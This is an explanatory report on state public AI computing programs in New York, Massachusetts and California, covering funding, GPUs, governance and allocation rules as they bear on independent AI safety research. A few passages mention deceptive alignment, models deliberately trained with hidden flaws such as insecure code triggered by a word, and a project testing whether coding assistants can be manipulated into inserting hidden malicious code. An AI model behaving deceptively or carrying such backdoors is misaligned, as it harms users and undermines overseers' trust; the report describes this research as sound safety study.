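# State and Regional Public AI Computing and Independent Safety Research

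## Public AI computing and what safety research needs from it

In a public compute program, a state or regional government funds or helps fund AI computing that university researchers and, in some places, companies can apply to use. New York's Empire AI, run by a consortium of universities, is one example. The programs mainly buy graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used to train and run most AI models.

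AI safety research is work meant to find, measure or reduce the risks of AI systems. Much of it takes place inside the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, where it competes for chips with the rest of the business. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a lab's computing as a single stock divided among training better models, serving customers and safety work, so more for one means less for the others. Researchers outside the labs don't have to compete with those other uses, but they have to find chips elsewhere.

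### Basic terms

Computing centers measure use in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one hour of use of one GPU, so a job that runs on four GPUs for 18 days uses 1,728 GPU-hours. An allocation is the amount of time on shared GPUs that a center grants to an institution or a project. A doctoral student might get 2,000 GPU-hours, enough to run that job once with 272 left over for mistakes. Researchers on a campus usually hold credits or hours, submit jobs to scheduling software and wait, often with significant delays, according to *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (Gil and Jha, 2024), the report of a workshop funded by the US National Science Foundation (NSF).

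The model determines what a researcher can do with those hours. Training sets a model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama, and run it on their own machines. A closed model stays on its developer's computers, and outsiders can use it only through the developer's service. To use OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, for example, a researcher sends text to OpenAI and pays for the reply. Researchers usually do this from their own programs, through an application programming interface (API).

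White-box access means access to a model's parameters and internal activity as well as its answers. With white-box access to Llama, a researcher can record the numbers that pass through its tenth layer while it answers a question, change some of them, and see whether the answer changes. Anyone with enough GPUs to run the model can get this access by downloading its weights. A paid API doesn't provide it, and Gil and Jha's workshop participants saw that as a real limit on the kinds of research an API can support.

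### What each kind of safety research consumes

Interpretability is the study of a model's internal computations to explain or predict its behavior. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, observes that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns. It adds that safety measures aimed only at behavior work poorly against failures such as deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves as its developers wish during training while pursuing different goals.

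One long-standing method is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train on the activity of one layer to find out whether it contains some piece of information. Another is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the activity into features a person may be able to name. By mid-2024, researchers could apply it to models with billions of parameters. Barez and colleagues leave open whether current methods are good enough for the failures that matter most. To use either method, researchers need the model's weights, not just its text replies, and GPUs to run the model repeatedly.

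Memory is the first obstacle. At the usual two bytes per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters fills 140 gigabytes before the experiment stores anything, and an A100, for years the standard data-center GPU in academic work, holds at most 80. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), an NSF-backed service at Northeastern University, keeps large open-weight models running on GPUs that researchers share. A researcher writes an experiment on a laptop, software called NNsight turns it into a graph of the values to read or change inside the model, and NDIF executes that graph remotely (Fiotto-Kaufman, Wallace and Bau, *NNsight and NDIF*, 2024). A separate copy of the model for every scientist would be "prohibitively expensive", according to Northeastern University's *National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) to advance the science of AI*. *NNsight and NDIF* also surveys the machine learning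 literature and finds a growing gap in the study of the internals of large models.

Evaluation is structured testing of what a model can do, what it tends to do and how well its safeguards hold. Evaluating an open-weight model takes GPUs, as interpretability does. A closed model runs on the developer's machines, so the tester has little need for GPUs of their own but needs money for the service or access granted by the developer. *Video2World* (2026) is a benchmark for coding agents, not a safety benchmark, but it gives an unusually complete account of costs. Running nine AI agents through its 222 tasks takes an estimated $9,700 in API fees and 286 GPU-hours to score the results. Even at five dollars per GPU-hour, the GPU bill would be $1,430, about a seventh of the API bill.

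GPU-hours on a state machine do not cover API fees or give safety testers more time with a model before its release. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) puts the cost of one large exercise, 21,730 agent runs across nine models and nine benchmarks, at about $40,000. In *EarlyEval* (2026), a single pass over one software-engineering benchmark costs more than $2,200 for the most expensive of three frontier models, and a working project may need dozens of passes. Some safety testers told Axios that they now get days with a model before release, down from weeks (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026).

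Some safety researchers study small models that they have trained to have a known flaw, such as writing insecure code whenever a certain word appears in the request. Because they know the flaw is there, they can check whether a detection method finds it. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes a similar project, in which a team built a system called MalInstructCoder to test whether an attacker could manipulate AI coding assistants into inserting hidden malicious code while their output looked normal.

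Planting a flaw in an existing open-weight model takes far less computing than training a model from scratch, but a researcher who wants to know when in training a flaw appears needs the whole training run. In *$100K or 100 Days*, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) measured how long such runs take. On four A100 GPUs, the one-billion-parameter language model Pythia-1B would take 18 days to train, and the 6.9-billion-parameter version would take 170. The 18 days assume carefully chosen methods for saving memory and time. With default settings, the same GPUs would take 41 days, so good engineering saved more time than doubling the hardware would have. Universities are short of people to do this engineering. Gil and Jha's participants reported that graduate students often run their groups' machines themselves, replacing software libraries and dealing with failed hardware, while researchers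 doing similar experiments in industry leave that work to others.

### The academic computing gap

Nearly all prominent new models come from companies. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), drawing on a list maintained by the research group Epoch AI, counts 95 notable models for 2025. Industry produced 87 of them (91.6%) and academia produced one; the rest came from collaborations and other bodies. The list is hand-picked, but no plausible alternative selection would reverse that ratio. Developers offered 45 of the 95 through an API, the most common form of release, and withheld the training code for 80. The leading companies also have internal systems more capable than any they offer the public, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out, so even a tester with unlimited API credit cannot reach their most capable systems.

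The usual source on academics' computing resources is a survey that Khandelwal and colleagues ran in April 2024. Fifty researchers at 35 institutions answered. The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, 85% had no budget for cloud computing, and only 10% had access to H100s, then the newest data-center chip. One described waits of up to two or three days for a GPU. The sample was small and consisted of people who happened to see the survey on Twitter, on Slack or through friends. The survey is now more than two and a half years old, but *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) still relied on it in November 2026.

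A newer figure exists, of a slightly different kind. Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, extracted GPU details from papers at three leading conferences on language processing. Among the 2025 papers that gave a count, 36% used one or two GPUs and 12% used nine or more, which leaves about half in between. The median paper's hardware had a peak speed of 1,248 trillion operations per second, against 91 in 2020. That is almost exactly four A100s. So the typical project still runs on a handful of GPUs, but much faster ones. (The sample includes papers by company researchers, who tend to report more hardware, so the academic median is probably lower. It also records what a paper used, which may be less than its authors could have had.)

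In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to measure whether the shortage matters for research. Foundation models are large models that developers train on broad data and others adapt to many tasks. From 34,828 papers that eight AI conferences accepted between 2022 and 2024, the team identified 5,889 about foundation models, used a language model to extract the GPU details, and then surveyed 229 first authors about their actual use. The median accepted paper used four GPUs, but the mean was 46 because a few papers used far more. GPU count correlated only modestly with citations, while total processing speed correlated more strongly. At the one conference that publishes its rejections, rejected papers had used somewhat less computing on average, but the distributions for accepted and rejected papers looked very similar.

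The underlying data are poor. Only 16.5% of the papers stated how many GPUs they used, and 46% of the authors whose own accounts the team could compare with their papers reported using more GPUs than the paper stated. Still, Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern using a different method. In their analysis, a tenfold increase in GPU capability was associated with a rise of only 3.5 percentage points in a paper's citation rank.

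Both studies cover only papers that people managed to write, and Gil and Jha report that academics steer their research agendas toward what the available resources allow. The studies therefore don't show that four GPUs are enough. If nobody could afford to attempt an experiment on the internals of a very large model, that experiment would not appear in citation data. Neither team examined safety research separately. The nearest category in Hao and colleagues' data, security, had a lower median GPU count than other fields, but the difference was not statistically significant. Hao and colleagues recommended shared and affordable computing for researchers who have little.

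A few rich universities have closed part of the gap on their own. Stanford University lists 248 H100s in its research cluster. Harvard's Kempner Institute can reserve nearly 400 H200s, a later chip, for a single project, and says very few universities can match that scale.

### National programs and the turn to the states

In the United States, the main national effort is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR). Since January 2024, its NSF-led pilot has connected researchers and teachers with computing, data and models from public and private providers. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that the pilot reached about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. NAIRR's stated goals include advancing "AI interpretability, security and trust". A separate NSF program, ACCESS, grants time on academic supercomputers, though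 Allen and Taufer report that researchers at the most research-intensive universities used roughly three-quarters of the computing time on such national resources between 2014 and 2023.

The states began to act while the federal effort was still provisional. As late as June 2025, *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure* (2025) criticized Congress for neither fully authorizing nor fully funding NAIRR, and NSF's $35 million award for a permanent operations center came only in September 2026. Market power was another argument for state computing. California's SB 1047, an AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, included a plan for a public computing resource called CalCompute. Natalie Foster, president of the advocacy group Economic Security Project, defended the plan after the veto in CalMatters' *If California actually wants to lead on AI*. Foster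 argued that Amazon, Google and Microsoft dominate the infrastructure, and that a "public option" would open it to researchers, government agencies and startups that the market prices out. Her case was about access and competition and did not include independent testing of AI systems, even though CalCompute came out of a safety bill.

People disagree about whether state computing expands the capacity for interpretability and evaluation outside the frontier labs. Some think it does, because it gives GPUs to people who can study open-weight models without a frontier lab's permission. Others think the programs mainly support general science, business and economic development, and capability research (work meant to make AI systems more able or cheaper), while safety work gets whatever share it happens to receive. Still others think safety researchers need computing less than they need money,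 skilled staff and, above all, access to closed models, which the labs control through their own access schemes.

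## Who pays for, owns and runs the programs

New York, Massachusetts and California have each taken steps toward a shared AI computer. New York's is already running, while Massachusetts has made its first grant and its partners have chosen a builder. In California, a law provides for a committee that would draw up a plan once the Legislature funds the committee. Universities either run the computer or are the preferred host in each state, so their administrators have much of the say over what it is for.

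### New York: a state facility run by a nonprofit

Governor Kathy Hochul announced Empire AI in her 2024 State of the State address, and it became law that spring. The statute (New York State Senate, *New York state empire artificial intelligence research program*, 2024) provides for two bodies. The Empire AI research institute is a state-owned computing facility at the University at Buffalo, a campus of the State University of New York (SUNY). The Empire AI consortium is a not-for-profit corporation that builds and manages the institute.

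The institute's one purpose under the statute is to promote responsible research that advances "ethical and public interest uses" of AI. Most of the remaining text is about construction and electricity. Contractors must work under a project labor agreement, a contract with the building unions that covers the whole job, and several state agencies must help the consortium find clean power and limit its use of fresh water. The legislature left the corporation to decide who may use the machines, how the members divide the time, and what counts as a public-interest use.

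The Empire AI corporation existed and had adopted bylaws by October 2024, according to *Governor Hochul Launches First Phase of Empire AI* (Governor Hochul's office, 2024). In that announcement, the governor's office gave AI safety as a reason for the project, arguing that large technology companies' growing control of computing has "enormous implications for AI safety and society at large". Safety is not among the announcement's research priorities, which include climate change, health disparities, drug discovery, education, food insecurity, urban poverty and, further down, cybersecurity and energy.

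The governor promised a board that would represent both the state and the universities. A list that Empire AI published in early 2025 has ten directors and two observers. Six of the directors came from the universities: Columbia, Cornell, New York University (NYU), Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, SUNY and the City University of New York (CUNY). The other four were

- Tom Secunda, a co-founder of the financial data company Bloomberg;
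- Elizabeth Fine, formerly Hochul's counsel;
- Douglas Grose of NY CREATES, a nonprofit that runs semiconductor research facilities in Albany;
- Robert Harrison, a professor at SUNY's Stony Brook University, who was interim executive director.

NYSTAR, the state's office for science and technology, had an observer but no director. The Simons Foundation, a private funder of basic science that donated the first machine, also had only an observer. Nobody on the list came from a frontier lab or an AI safety organization.

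The board has changed since then. In June 2025, *Empire AI, housed at UB, awarded $40 million, Gov. Hochul says* (Nealon, 2025) described Venu Govindaraju, the University at Buffalo's vice president for research, as a director. Secunda, who is also one of the project's donors through a family foundation, is now the chair. Hochul's office announced a search for a permanent executive director in October 2024, but Harrison still had the interim title in December 2025.

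Empire AI's seven original members were the six universities and university systems with seats on its board, plus the Flatiron Institute, the Simons Foundation's research center. Mount Sinai's Icahn School of Medicine, the University of Rochester and the Rochester Institute of Technology joined in 2025, bringing the total to ten. SUNY counts as one member but has four participating universities, at Albany, Binghamton, Buffalo and Stony Brook.

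### Where New York's $500 million comes from

Officials usually describe Empire AI as a project of "more than $500 million", a figure that combines two rounds of funding. In October 2024 the governor's office put the total at over $400 million: $250 million in state capital, $25 million from SUNY over ten years, and more than $125 million from the founding institutions and private donors. The 2025 expansion added $90 million in state capital, $50 million from the new members, and $25 million in SUNY operating money over ten years, the Rochester Beacon reported in *UR, RIT join artificial intelligence consortium*.

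The state capital adds up to $340 million, which Hochul now gives as the maximum. SUNY's second $25 million may be new money or the first $25 million announced again. The total is $565 million if it is new and $540 million if it isn't. Either way, the state and SUNY together provide a little over two-thirds. Members and donors provide the rest, a large private share for a facility that the state owns.

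The state releases its capital in stages. Empire State Development, the state's economic development agency, had to approve the $40 million for the second machine and did so in June 2025, according to CNYBJ, a central New York business journal. The agency can therefore influence the project's pace and scale, even though it doesn't run the computer.

*Empire AI Impact Analysis* (2025), by the consulting firm HR&A Advisors, has the best breakdown of spending. The firm wrote it for a support group, Friends of Empire AI, and so had an interest in presenting the project well. Its forecasts of economic benefit deserve some suspicion, but its cost figures draw on Empire AI's own data. The study puts the cost at $14 million for the first machine, Alpha; $42 million for the second, Beta; and $140 million for the permanent center, Gamma, for a total of $196 million between 2024 and 2027. About $106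 million of that goes to suppliers outside New York, mainly because most computing equipment comes from elsewhere.

More than $300 million of the announced funding therefore falls outside these three phases. Some of it will pay for operations, and HR&A expected other major equipment purchases after 2027. GPUs age quickly, so a program that spent everything on its first machines would have an obsolete computer within a few years and no money to replace it.

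### Alpha, Beta and Gamma

Alpha began operating in October 2024 in an existing building on the University at Buffalo's downtown campus. Empire AI gave its size as 96 GPUs, but Columbia University's *Empire AI* page lists 13 servers with eight H100s each, which would be 104. In the fall of 2025 the consortium expanded Alpha to 24 servers, 18 with H100s and six with the newer H200s, so it now has 192 GPUs.

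Beta came online on August 5, 2026, according to *Governor Hochul Announces Empire AI Beta Fully Online* (Governor Hochul's office, 2026). It has 288 Nvidia B200 GPUs in four racks of 72, plus 60 servers without GPUs for preparing data and ordinary scientific computing. Nvidia designed each rack so that its 72 GPUs exchange data fast enough to work together on one large model, which is useful for interpretability. A 70-billion-parameter model is too big for a single A100 but fits on a single B200, and even a trillion-parameter open-weight model takes up only part of one rack.

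The governor's office credits Beta with 11 times Alpha's capacity for training models and 40 times its capacity for running them. Those multiples are probably generous. In its own accounts, the consortium treats an hour on a Beta GPU as worth two hours on an Alpha GPU. By that measure Beta is equal to 576 Alpha GPUs, which is about five and a half times the original Alpha and three times the enlarged one. (The consortium's rate is a price as well as a measure of speed, so it may undervalue the new chips. The official multiples may also count low-precision arithmetic, which newer chips do very fast and which suits some jobs and not others.)

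The two machines have 480 GPUs in total, shared by ten institutions. That is far more than the handful a typical academic project uses, and somewhat more than the nearly 400 that Harvard's Kempner Institute can reserve for one project. But HR&A notes that training a model like GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, takes months on thousands of GPUs. Researchers at New York universities can use Beta to study and modify existing models or train small ones, but they will not train a frontier model on it.

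Researchers in other fields also want to use Beta. More than 300 projects were waiting when it opened, in areas that included health care, climate science, manufacturing and public safety. Medical research is particularly limited because Columbia tells its researchers not to put sensitive data, such as identifiable patient records, on the system. Columbia expects part of Beta to meet the standards for such data by late 2026 or early 2027.

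Gamma, the permanent center, is late. In early 2025 Empire AI still expected to finish it in 2026. By December 2025 HR&A put completion in 2027, and in August 2026 the governor's office put it at the end of 2027 and described construction as continuing. Officials broke ground on November 19, 2026. The University at Buffalo now expects the center to operate from late summer 2028 (*Officials break ground on Empire AI's permanent home at UB*, 2026). Columbia reported the same ceremony with a completion date of early 2028, so the building may be ready some months before the computer. Empire AI's *Who We Are* still lists the end of 2027.

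The new building will cover 46,000 square feet on the university's North Campus, run on hydropower and send its waste heat to other campus buildings. In July 2026 Hochul signed an executive order that paused discretionary state permits for new hyperscale data centers pending new rules, but the order exempts research facilities, including Empire AI.

HR&A expected Gamma to be at least five times as powerful as Alpha and Beta, but the budget makes that look difficult, at least at first. Beta cost about $139,000 per GPU, including storage and networking. HR&A estimated that Gamma would spend $76 million outside New York. If all of that bought equipment at Beta's price, it would pay for about 550 more B200s, roughly 1.4 times what Alpha and Beta offer now by the consortium's accounting. Reaching five times would require chips that do much more per dollar, or further purchases after the building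 opens. Both are quite possible by 2028, but the $140 million doesn't account for either.

Because of the delay, New York's shared computing supply will stay near its present level for almost two years unless the consortium enlarges Alpha or Beta again. Safety researchers will share that supply with the 300 projects already waiting. New York's new AI testing center at Binghamton University will also use Empire AI's computing, according to News 12's *New York launches first-in-the-nation AI research institute to test powerful systems* (2026).

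### Massachusetts: a grant to the universities' data center

Massachusetts didn't have to create an operator, because it already had one. The Massachusetts Green High Performance Computing Center (MGHPCC) is a nonprofit data center in Holyoke, an old mill city with its own hydroelectric power. Boston University, Harvard, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Northeastern, the University of Massachusetts and Yale run it together and pay for its operation. (Yale is in Connecticut, which has a program of its own.)

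In May 2025 the state gave MGHPCC $31 million to build a system called Artificial Intelligence Compute Resources, or AICR. The money came through the Massachusetts AI Hub, which Governor Maura Healey's administration launched in 2024 to promote AI in the state. The hub belongs to the Massachusetts Technology Collaborative (MassTech), a public agency for economic development. The Massachusetts AI Hub's *Artificial Intelligence Compute Resources* describes the grant as the first phase of a planned $120 million public and private investment.

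When the partners chose a builder, in late 2025 or later, MassTech announced that the six universities would match the state's $31 million and that total funding should pass $120 million by 2030. The state's share is about a quarter of that total, and a full match would bring the secure funding to $62 million, or about half. The other $58 million or so is only forecast, and the announcement doesn't identify who will provide it.

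Cambridge Computer, which assembles systems for universities, is building the machine with equipment from Dell and storage from VAST Data. MassTech described it as having "hundreds" of Nvidia B200 and RTX GPUs but did not give a count for either. RTX cards are generally cheaper than B200s and have less memory, so they suit smaller models. At Beta's price per GPU, $62 million would buy about 450 B200s. AICR could therefore be about as large as New York's present system, or much smaller if the first purchase uses only part of the money.

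The main difference from New York is that Empire AI serves researchers at its member institutions, while Massachusetts wants AICR to serve startups and other businesses as well. The AI Hub has promised at least 40% of the computing time to startups, entrepreneurs and partner institutions, a group that includes nonprofits and colleges outside the six. So in principle, a nonprofit that tests AI systems could get time without belonging to a member university. But it would share the same 40% with the startups, and the hub hasn't divided that share among them.

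Eric Paley, the Massachusetts economic development secretary, said the state will use AICR for research that "fuels innovation, job creation and new business formation". State officials also talk about "responsible" AI, but the published commitments are about money, users and clean energy, and none sets time aside for studying the risks of AI.

It is unclear whether AICR is running yet, and a public project of this size should be clearer about that. In early December 2026, MGHPCC still described itself as working with the AI Hub to create the system. Its project page has no opening date, usage figures or instructions for applicants. The AI Hub's page, as it stood a year earlier, asked interested people to fill in a form. The machine may be in place with early users testing it, but there is no sign of a general opening.

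It is also only partly clear who governs access. MGHPCC oversees construction and installation. The AI Hub describes a formal partnership between the state and the six universities, with support from MassTech and the state's offices for economic development and for technology. These parties will presumably make the rules, but the description doesn't identify a committee that chooses projects or specify who decides when a startup and a university laboratory want the same GPUs. The 40% promise is the state's clearest means of control over a machine that the universities' own data center will run.

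### California: a planning committee without a budget

California's CalCompute is the only one of these programs that began in AI safety legislation. After SB 1047 was vetoed, Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote that bill, revived the plan in 2025 in SB 53. The March 2025 version, in AGORA's *California SB 53 March 2025 (CalCompute and Whistleblowers)* (2025), covered only the public computer and protection for employees who report dangers at AI developers. The Legislature later added safety reporting rules for frontier developers, and Governor Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025.

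The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) provides for a 14-member consortium to design a "public cloud computing cluster". The consortium would sit within the Government Operations Agency, the state department that oversees California's administration and technology, and would dissolve when it submits its report. Somebody else would have to build and operate whatever it proposed, whereas New York's consortium has a budget line and runs machines.

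CalCompute must include a "fully owned and hosted cloud platform", staff to run it, and staff to train and support its users. The ownership requirement seems to rule out a program that only buys its users time on Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud. The consortium must also make reasonable efforts to place CalCompute within the University of California (UC), which could then accept private donations for it.

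The report is due on January 1, 2027, and the law requires seven elements:

1. a survey of the public, private and nonprofit cloud computing that California already has;
2. the cost of building and maintaining CalCompute, and possible sources of money;
3. a governance structure and a plan for running it;
4. rules for its use, including a process for choosing users and projects;
5. an analysis of the state's technology workforce and of fair routes into it;
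6. details of any proposed deals with companies or other nongovernmental bodies, showing that they fit the ownership and UC requirements;
7. ways to give priority to the current public-sector workforce.

The law leaves open the fourth element, which would determine how much CalCompute does for safety research. The consortium's framework must advance AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable" by, at a minimum, fostering research that benefits the public and widening access to computing. Interpretability and evaluation research would easily fit that description, but so would a startup's new product if enough people found it useful.

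SB 53 also requires large frontier developers to describe how they use outside parties to assess catastrophic risks, and to report how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing each new model. The Legislature could have connected these safety rules to CalCompute by giving those evaluators a claim on the public computer, but the statute does not connect the two.

The Secretary of Government Operations, who heads the agency, would appoint eight of the 14 members: four from universities and national laboratories, and four experts in technology and AI. The Speaker of the Assembly would appoint three representatives of labor organizations, and the Senate Rules Committee three people from interested groups, such as ethicists and consumer advocates. In the March draft, the secretary's eight seats weren't tied to particular groups, and staff from other state departments could fill some of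 them. The final version reserves no seat for AI safety, although a safety researcher could qualify as an academic, an expert or a public advocate.

Under its last clause, the CalCompute section of SB 53 becomes operative only when the Legislature appropriates money for it, and the bill itself appropriated none. Until then, there is no consortium to appoint and, strictly speaking, its deadline does not apply.

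State records show no sign that this has happened. The Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee No. 4 Agenda* (2026) listed five items for the Government Operations Agency's central office on May 28, 2026. They covered an education program, a civil rights office, data sharing and two proposals on federal Pell Grants, and none was titled CalCompute. The state's register of required reports lists the CalCompute plan as the Government Operations Agency's *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*. As of August 2026, the entry had a due date but no filing.

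That evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. The agenda is one subcommittee's list from before the Legislature passed its budget, and an agency wouldn't normally file a report months early. The most explicit statement comes from the UC CalCompute Coalition, an advocacy group outside the government, which wrote in May 2026 that the consortium had no members and that appointments would have to wait for an appropriation. The coalition wants the consortium to exist, so it had little reason to overlook an appropriation. It is collecting nominations for the 14 seats, doing its own research on the seven elements and lobbying for the money. Its name and web page look official enough that a reader could easily mistake its work for the state's.

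As of December 2026, CalCompute most likely has no money and no members, and the report is due in less than a month. Even if the Legislature funded it in the summer budget, 14 unpaid members would have had about six months to design a statewide computing service from scratch.

California's public colleges are also considering their own AI computing. According to KQED's *Why California's Universities Are Setting Up Their Own AI Data Centers* (2026), a CalMatters story from late November, the community college system is asking the state for $21 million next year for a more independent AI network. UC is considering something similar but has made no formal proposal. The main aim is to give students and staff an alternative to ChatGPT and other commercial products, and computers that answer students' questions all day would have little capacity left for experiments. But these plans could compete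 with CalCompute for state money, or provide a starting point for it.

### What the states get for their money

| | Empire AI (New York) | AICR (Massachusetts) | CalCompute (California) |
|---|---|---|---|
| State money | Up to $340 million in capital, plus SUNY's contribution | $31 million grant | None by May 2026, according to the UC CalCompute Coalition |
| Planned total | More than $500 million | More than $120 million by 2030 | No estimate yet |
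| Other payers | Member institutions, Simons Foundation, Secunda Family Foundation | Six universities; source of the remainder unclear | Private donors, if UC hosts it |
| GPUs | 192 H100s and H200s, 288 B200s | "Hundreds" of B200s and RTX cards | None |
| Home | State-owned facility at the University at Buffalo | Nonprofit data center in Holyoke | UC, if possible |
| Operator | Nonprofit consortium of ten institutions | MGHPCC, run by six universities | Undecided |
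| Control | Board on which universities had six of ten seats in early 2025 | State and universities in partnership; no project committee named | 14 appointed planners, then a structure they recommend |
| Intended users | Researchers at member institutions | Universities, startups, businesses, nonprofits | Undecided |
| Position in December 2026 | Running; permanent center due in late summer 2028 | No opening date on MGHPCC's page | Plan due January 1, 2027 |

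A state's share of the cost does not reliably predict how much control it has. New York pays for most of Empire AI and owns the facility, yet the universities held a majority of the board and the state's technology office could only observe. Massachusetts pays about a quarter of AICR's planned cost and in return was promised that at least 40% of the computing time would go to users outside the six universities. If New York wanted a fixed share of Beta for safety research, it would have to persuade the consortium, change the law, or make this a condition of its next payment.

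Leaving the decisions to universities has advantages. Universities know which experiments are feasible, while a governor's office would soon start choosing projects for their popularity. University control also gives researchers some protection from political pressure when they study products sold by a state's largest companies. The disadvantage is that safety research has no special claim and must compete with medicine, climate science and engineering, all fields in which the member universities have many more faculty.

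Some states support large machines through a single public university. HR&A compares Empire AI, New York's consortium, with HiPerGator, which belongs to the University of Florida and serves researchers associated with it. Florida's arrangement is simpler because one institution buys the computer and decides who uses it, but it leaves out everyone at the state's other universities. Sharing across institutions is the main thing Empire AI adds.

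More regions may soon copy the consortium model, because the federal government has started to pay for it. In August 2026 Hochul's office welcomed a new NSF program, State and Regional AI Infrastructure Hubs, and said that NSF had modeled it on Empire AI, though New York has an obvious interest in saying so. Federal money would give NSF a say in regional programs, because a program that depends on an NSF grant has to meet NSF's conditions as well as its own state's. NSF already lists interpretability among the goals of its national computing program.

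## Who may apply, what it costs and how projects are chosen

Every Empire AI project needs a principal investigator (PI). This is a researcher, usually a faculty member, whom an institution allows to lead a project and apply for resources. The PI applies through their own university, which also makes most of the selection decisions. Each member university runs its own competition for time on the same two machines, and the rules on price, paperwork and eligibility differ by campus.

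### From proposal to running job

The University at Buffalo calls for proposals once a year, and the 2025 call closed in September 2025. A campus committee reviews the proposals and tells the principal investigators which ones won. University staff then set up each project, and Empire AI's staff review and activate it, according to the university's *Empire AI Cluster Information*. Empire AI's review looks mostly administrative, because the campus has already made its award by then and the universities divide the computing time among their own projects.

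Buffalo told unsuccessful applicants that there were "many more proposals than the system can support". It advised them to practice on the campus's own computers before the next call, which it expected later in 2026. Between calls, a principal investigator can ask for spare computing time. Buffalo's research office screens the request and passes it to Empire AI, which decides based on what is available.

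A yearly call suits a long biology project better than a study of an open-weight model released last week. Even a PI who already has time on the machines may be unable to switch to the new model, because the consortium's *Terms and conditions of use of Empire AI resources* restrict each project to its approved activities.

Successful projects receive service units (SUs), Empire AI's unit of account. One SU covers an hour on one Alpha GPU, and an hour on a Beta GPU uses two. SUs don't reserve a GPU. Researchers submit each job to a queue, and scheduling software called Slurm sets the order in which jobs run.

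On Alpha, Slurm scores the waiting jobs every hour. Arias gives the weights in *The Empire AI Alpha Fairshare and Performance Model*: 50,000 for having used little of the machine recently, 10,000 for time spent waiting and 5,000 for job size. Slurm rates each factor from 0 to 1. A light user rated 0.9 on recent use leads a heavy user rated 0.3 by 30,000 points. The heavy user can gain at most 15,000 from the other two factors, so their job stays behind until their recent use counts for less. No institution may occupy more than 96 of Alpha's 192 GPUs at once, and no researcher may run more than 30 jobs at a time. A small safety group that uses the machine now and then should do fairly well under these rules, provided it has an allocation.

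The rules on job size suit small experiments less well. At Buffalo, researchers who request a single GPU on Alpha get an RTX 6000, which is less powerful than an H100. Beta rejects jobs of fewer than four GPUs. A researcher whose model fits on one B200 is still charged for four, at eight SUs an hour, but may be able to use the other three by running several experiments at once in the same job.

A project that uses up its SUs doesn't go into debt, but its members lose access to the normal queues. For three months they can still use a free, low-priority queue, where other people's jobs may interrupt theirs. This could still be useful for experiments that are short and easy to restart. After the first month, Empire AI asks each user to cut their files to 100 gigabytes. After the second, it gives users a month to remove everything before it deletes their accounts, and it keeps no backups.

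The PI can ask for more SUs before that happens. Columbia accepts these requests throughout the year and decides them case by case. For a new allocation, Empire AI also requires a short report on the previous one and a one-slide summary. It publishes these reports along with each project's title, abstract and statement of broader impact.

### What a service unit buys

Columbia University gives the two machines' total output as 6.3 million SUs a year, slightly less than the 6.7 million or so they would produce if every GPU ran for all 8,760 hours. Alpha's 192 GPUs produce 192 SUs an hour, and Beta's 288 GPUs, each counted double, produce 576.

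Alpha's expansion probably explains most of the difference. The 6.3 million figure goes back at least to August 2025, when Harrison (2025) set out the accounting in *Service units and allocations for Alpha+Beta*. Without the six H200 servers, Alpha would have 144 GPUs, and the same calculation would give 6.31 million. The close match may be partly luck, because the official total also includes some storage. Both calculations assume every GPU is busy all year, which no shared computer achieves, so researchers will get somewhat less.

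Each institution's share is 700,000 SUs. Nine shares make exactly 6.3 million, although the consortium has ten members. Ten shares would need 7 million, more than the machines could deliver running continuously. The nine shares probably go to the universities and the medical school, the only members eligible for the 2025 call, and the Flatiron Institute probably gets its time some other way. SUNY's four participating universities split a single share. If they split it evenly, Buffalo, which houses the machines, would get 175,000 SUs, compared with Columbia's 700,000.

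An approved project at Columbia can request up to 2,000 SUs at first, which would buy any one of the following:

| Resource | Price in SUs | What 2,000 SUs buy |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha GPU | 1 per hour | 2,000 GPU-hours |
| Beta GPU | 2 per hour | 1,000 GPU-hours |
| Alpha GPU, priority queue | 2 per hour | 1,000 GPU-hours |
| Beta GPU, priority queue | 4 per hour | 500 GPU-hours |
| Server without GPUs | 0.5 per hour | 4,000 server-hours |
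| Storage | 8.333 per terabyte per month | 20 terabytes for a year |

One SU costs $0.50, so 2,000 SUs cost $1,000. Columbia pays half and the PI covers the other $500, though some schools and departments pay part of the PI's share. On Alpha, that share is 25 cents per GPU-hour.

Harrison assumed that each institution would have about 35 projects averaging 20,000 SUs each, ten times the size of Columbia's first grant. At the full price, such a project would cost $10,000. Harrison estimated that the same computing would cost about $80,000 on Amazon's cloud, so Empire AI charges roughly an eighth of the commercial rate. It can charge less because the state and the donors bought the equipment. Even if users paid for every SU, the charges would bring in only $3.15 million a year, while Beta alone cost $42 million.

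At these prices, cost is unlikely to stop many eligible safety researchers from using the machines. Getting a large enough allocation will be harder than paying for it. Columbia's share would cover 350 projects if each received only the first 2,000 SUs, but only 35 at Harrison's average.

### How the campuses differ

Columbia accepts proposals only from full-time appointees whose positions make them eligible to be PIs. Cornell similarly requires PI status at Cornell University, Cornell Tech or Weill Cornell Medicine, according to a listing by the grant-search service Granted AI. Cornell applicants fill in one form for the university and another for Empire AI. According to the same listing, Cornell's provost covered the whole cost through November 2026, after which each SU costs $0.50. Unless Cornell has extended the subsidy, its researchers began paying this month, at twice Columbia's rate.

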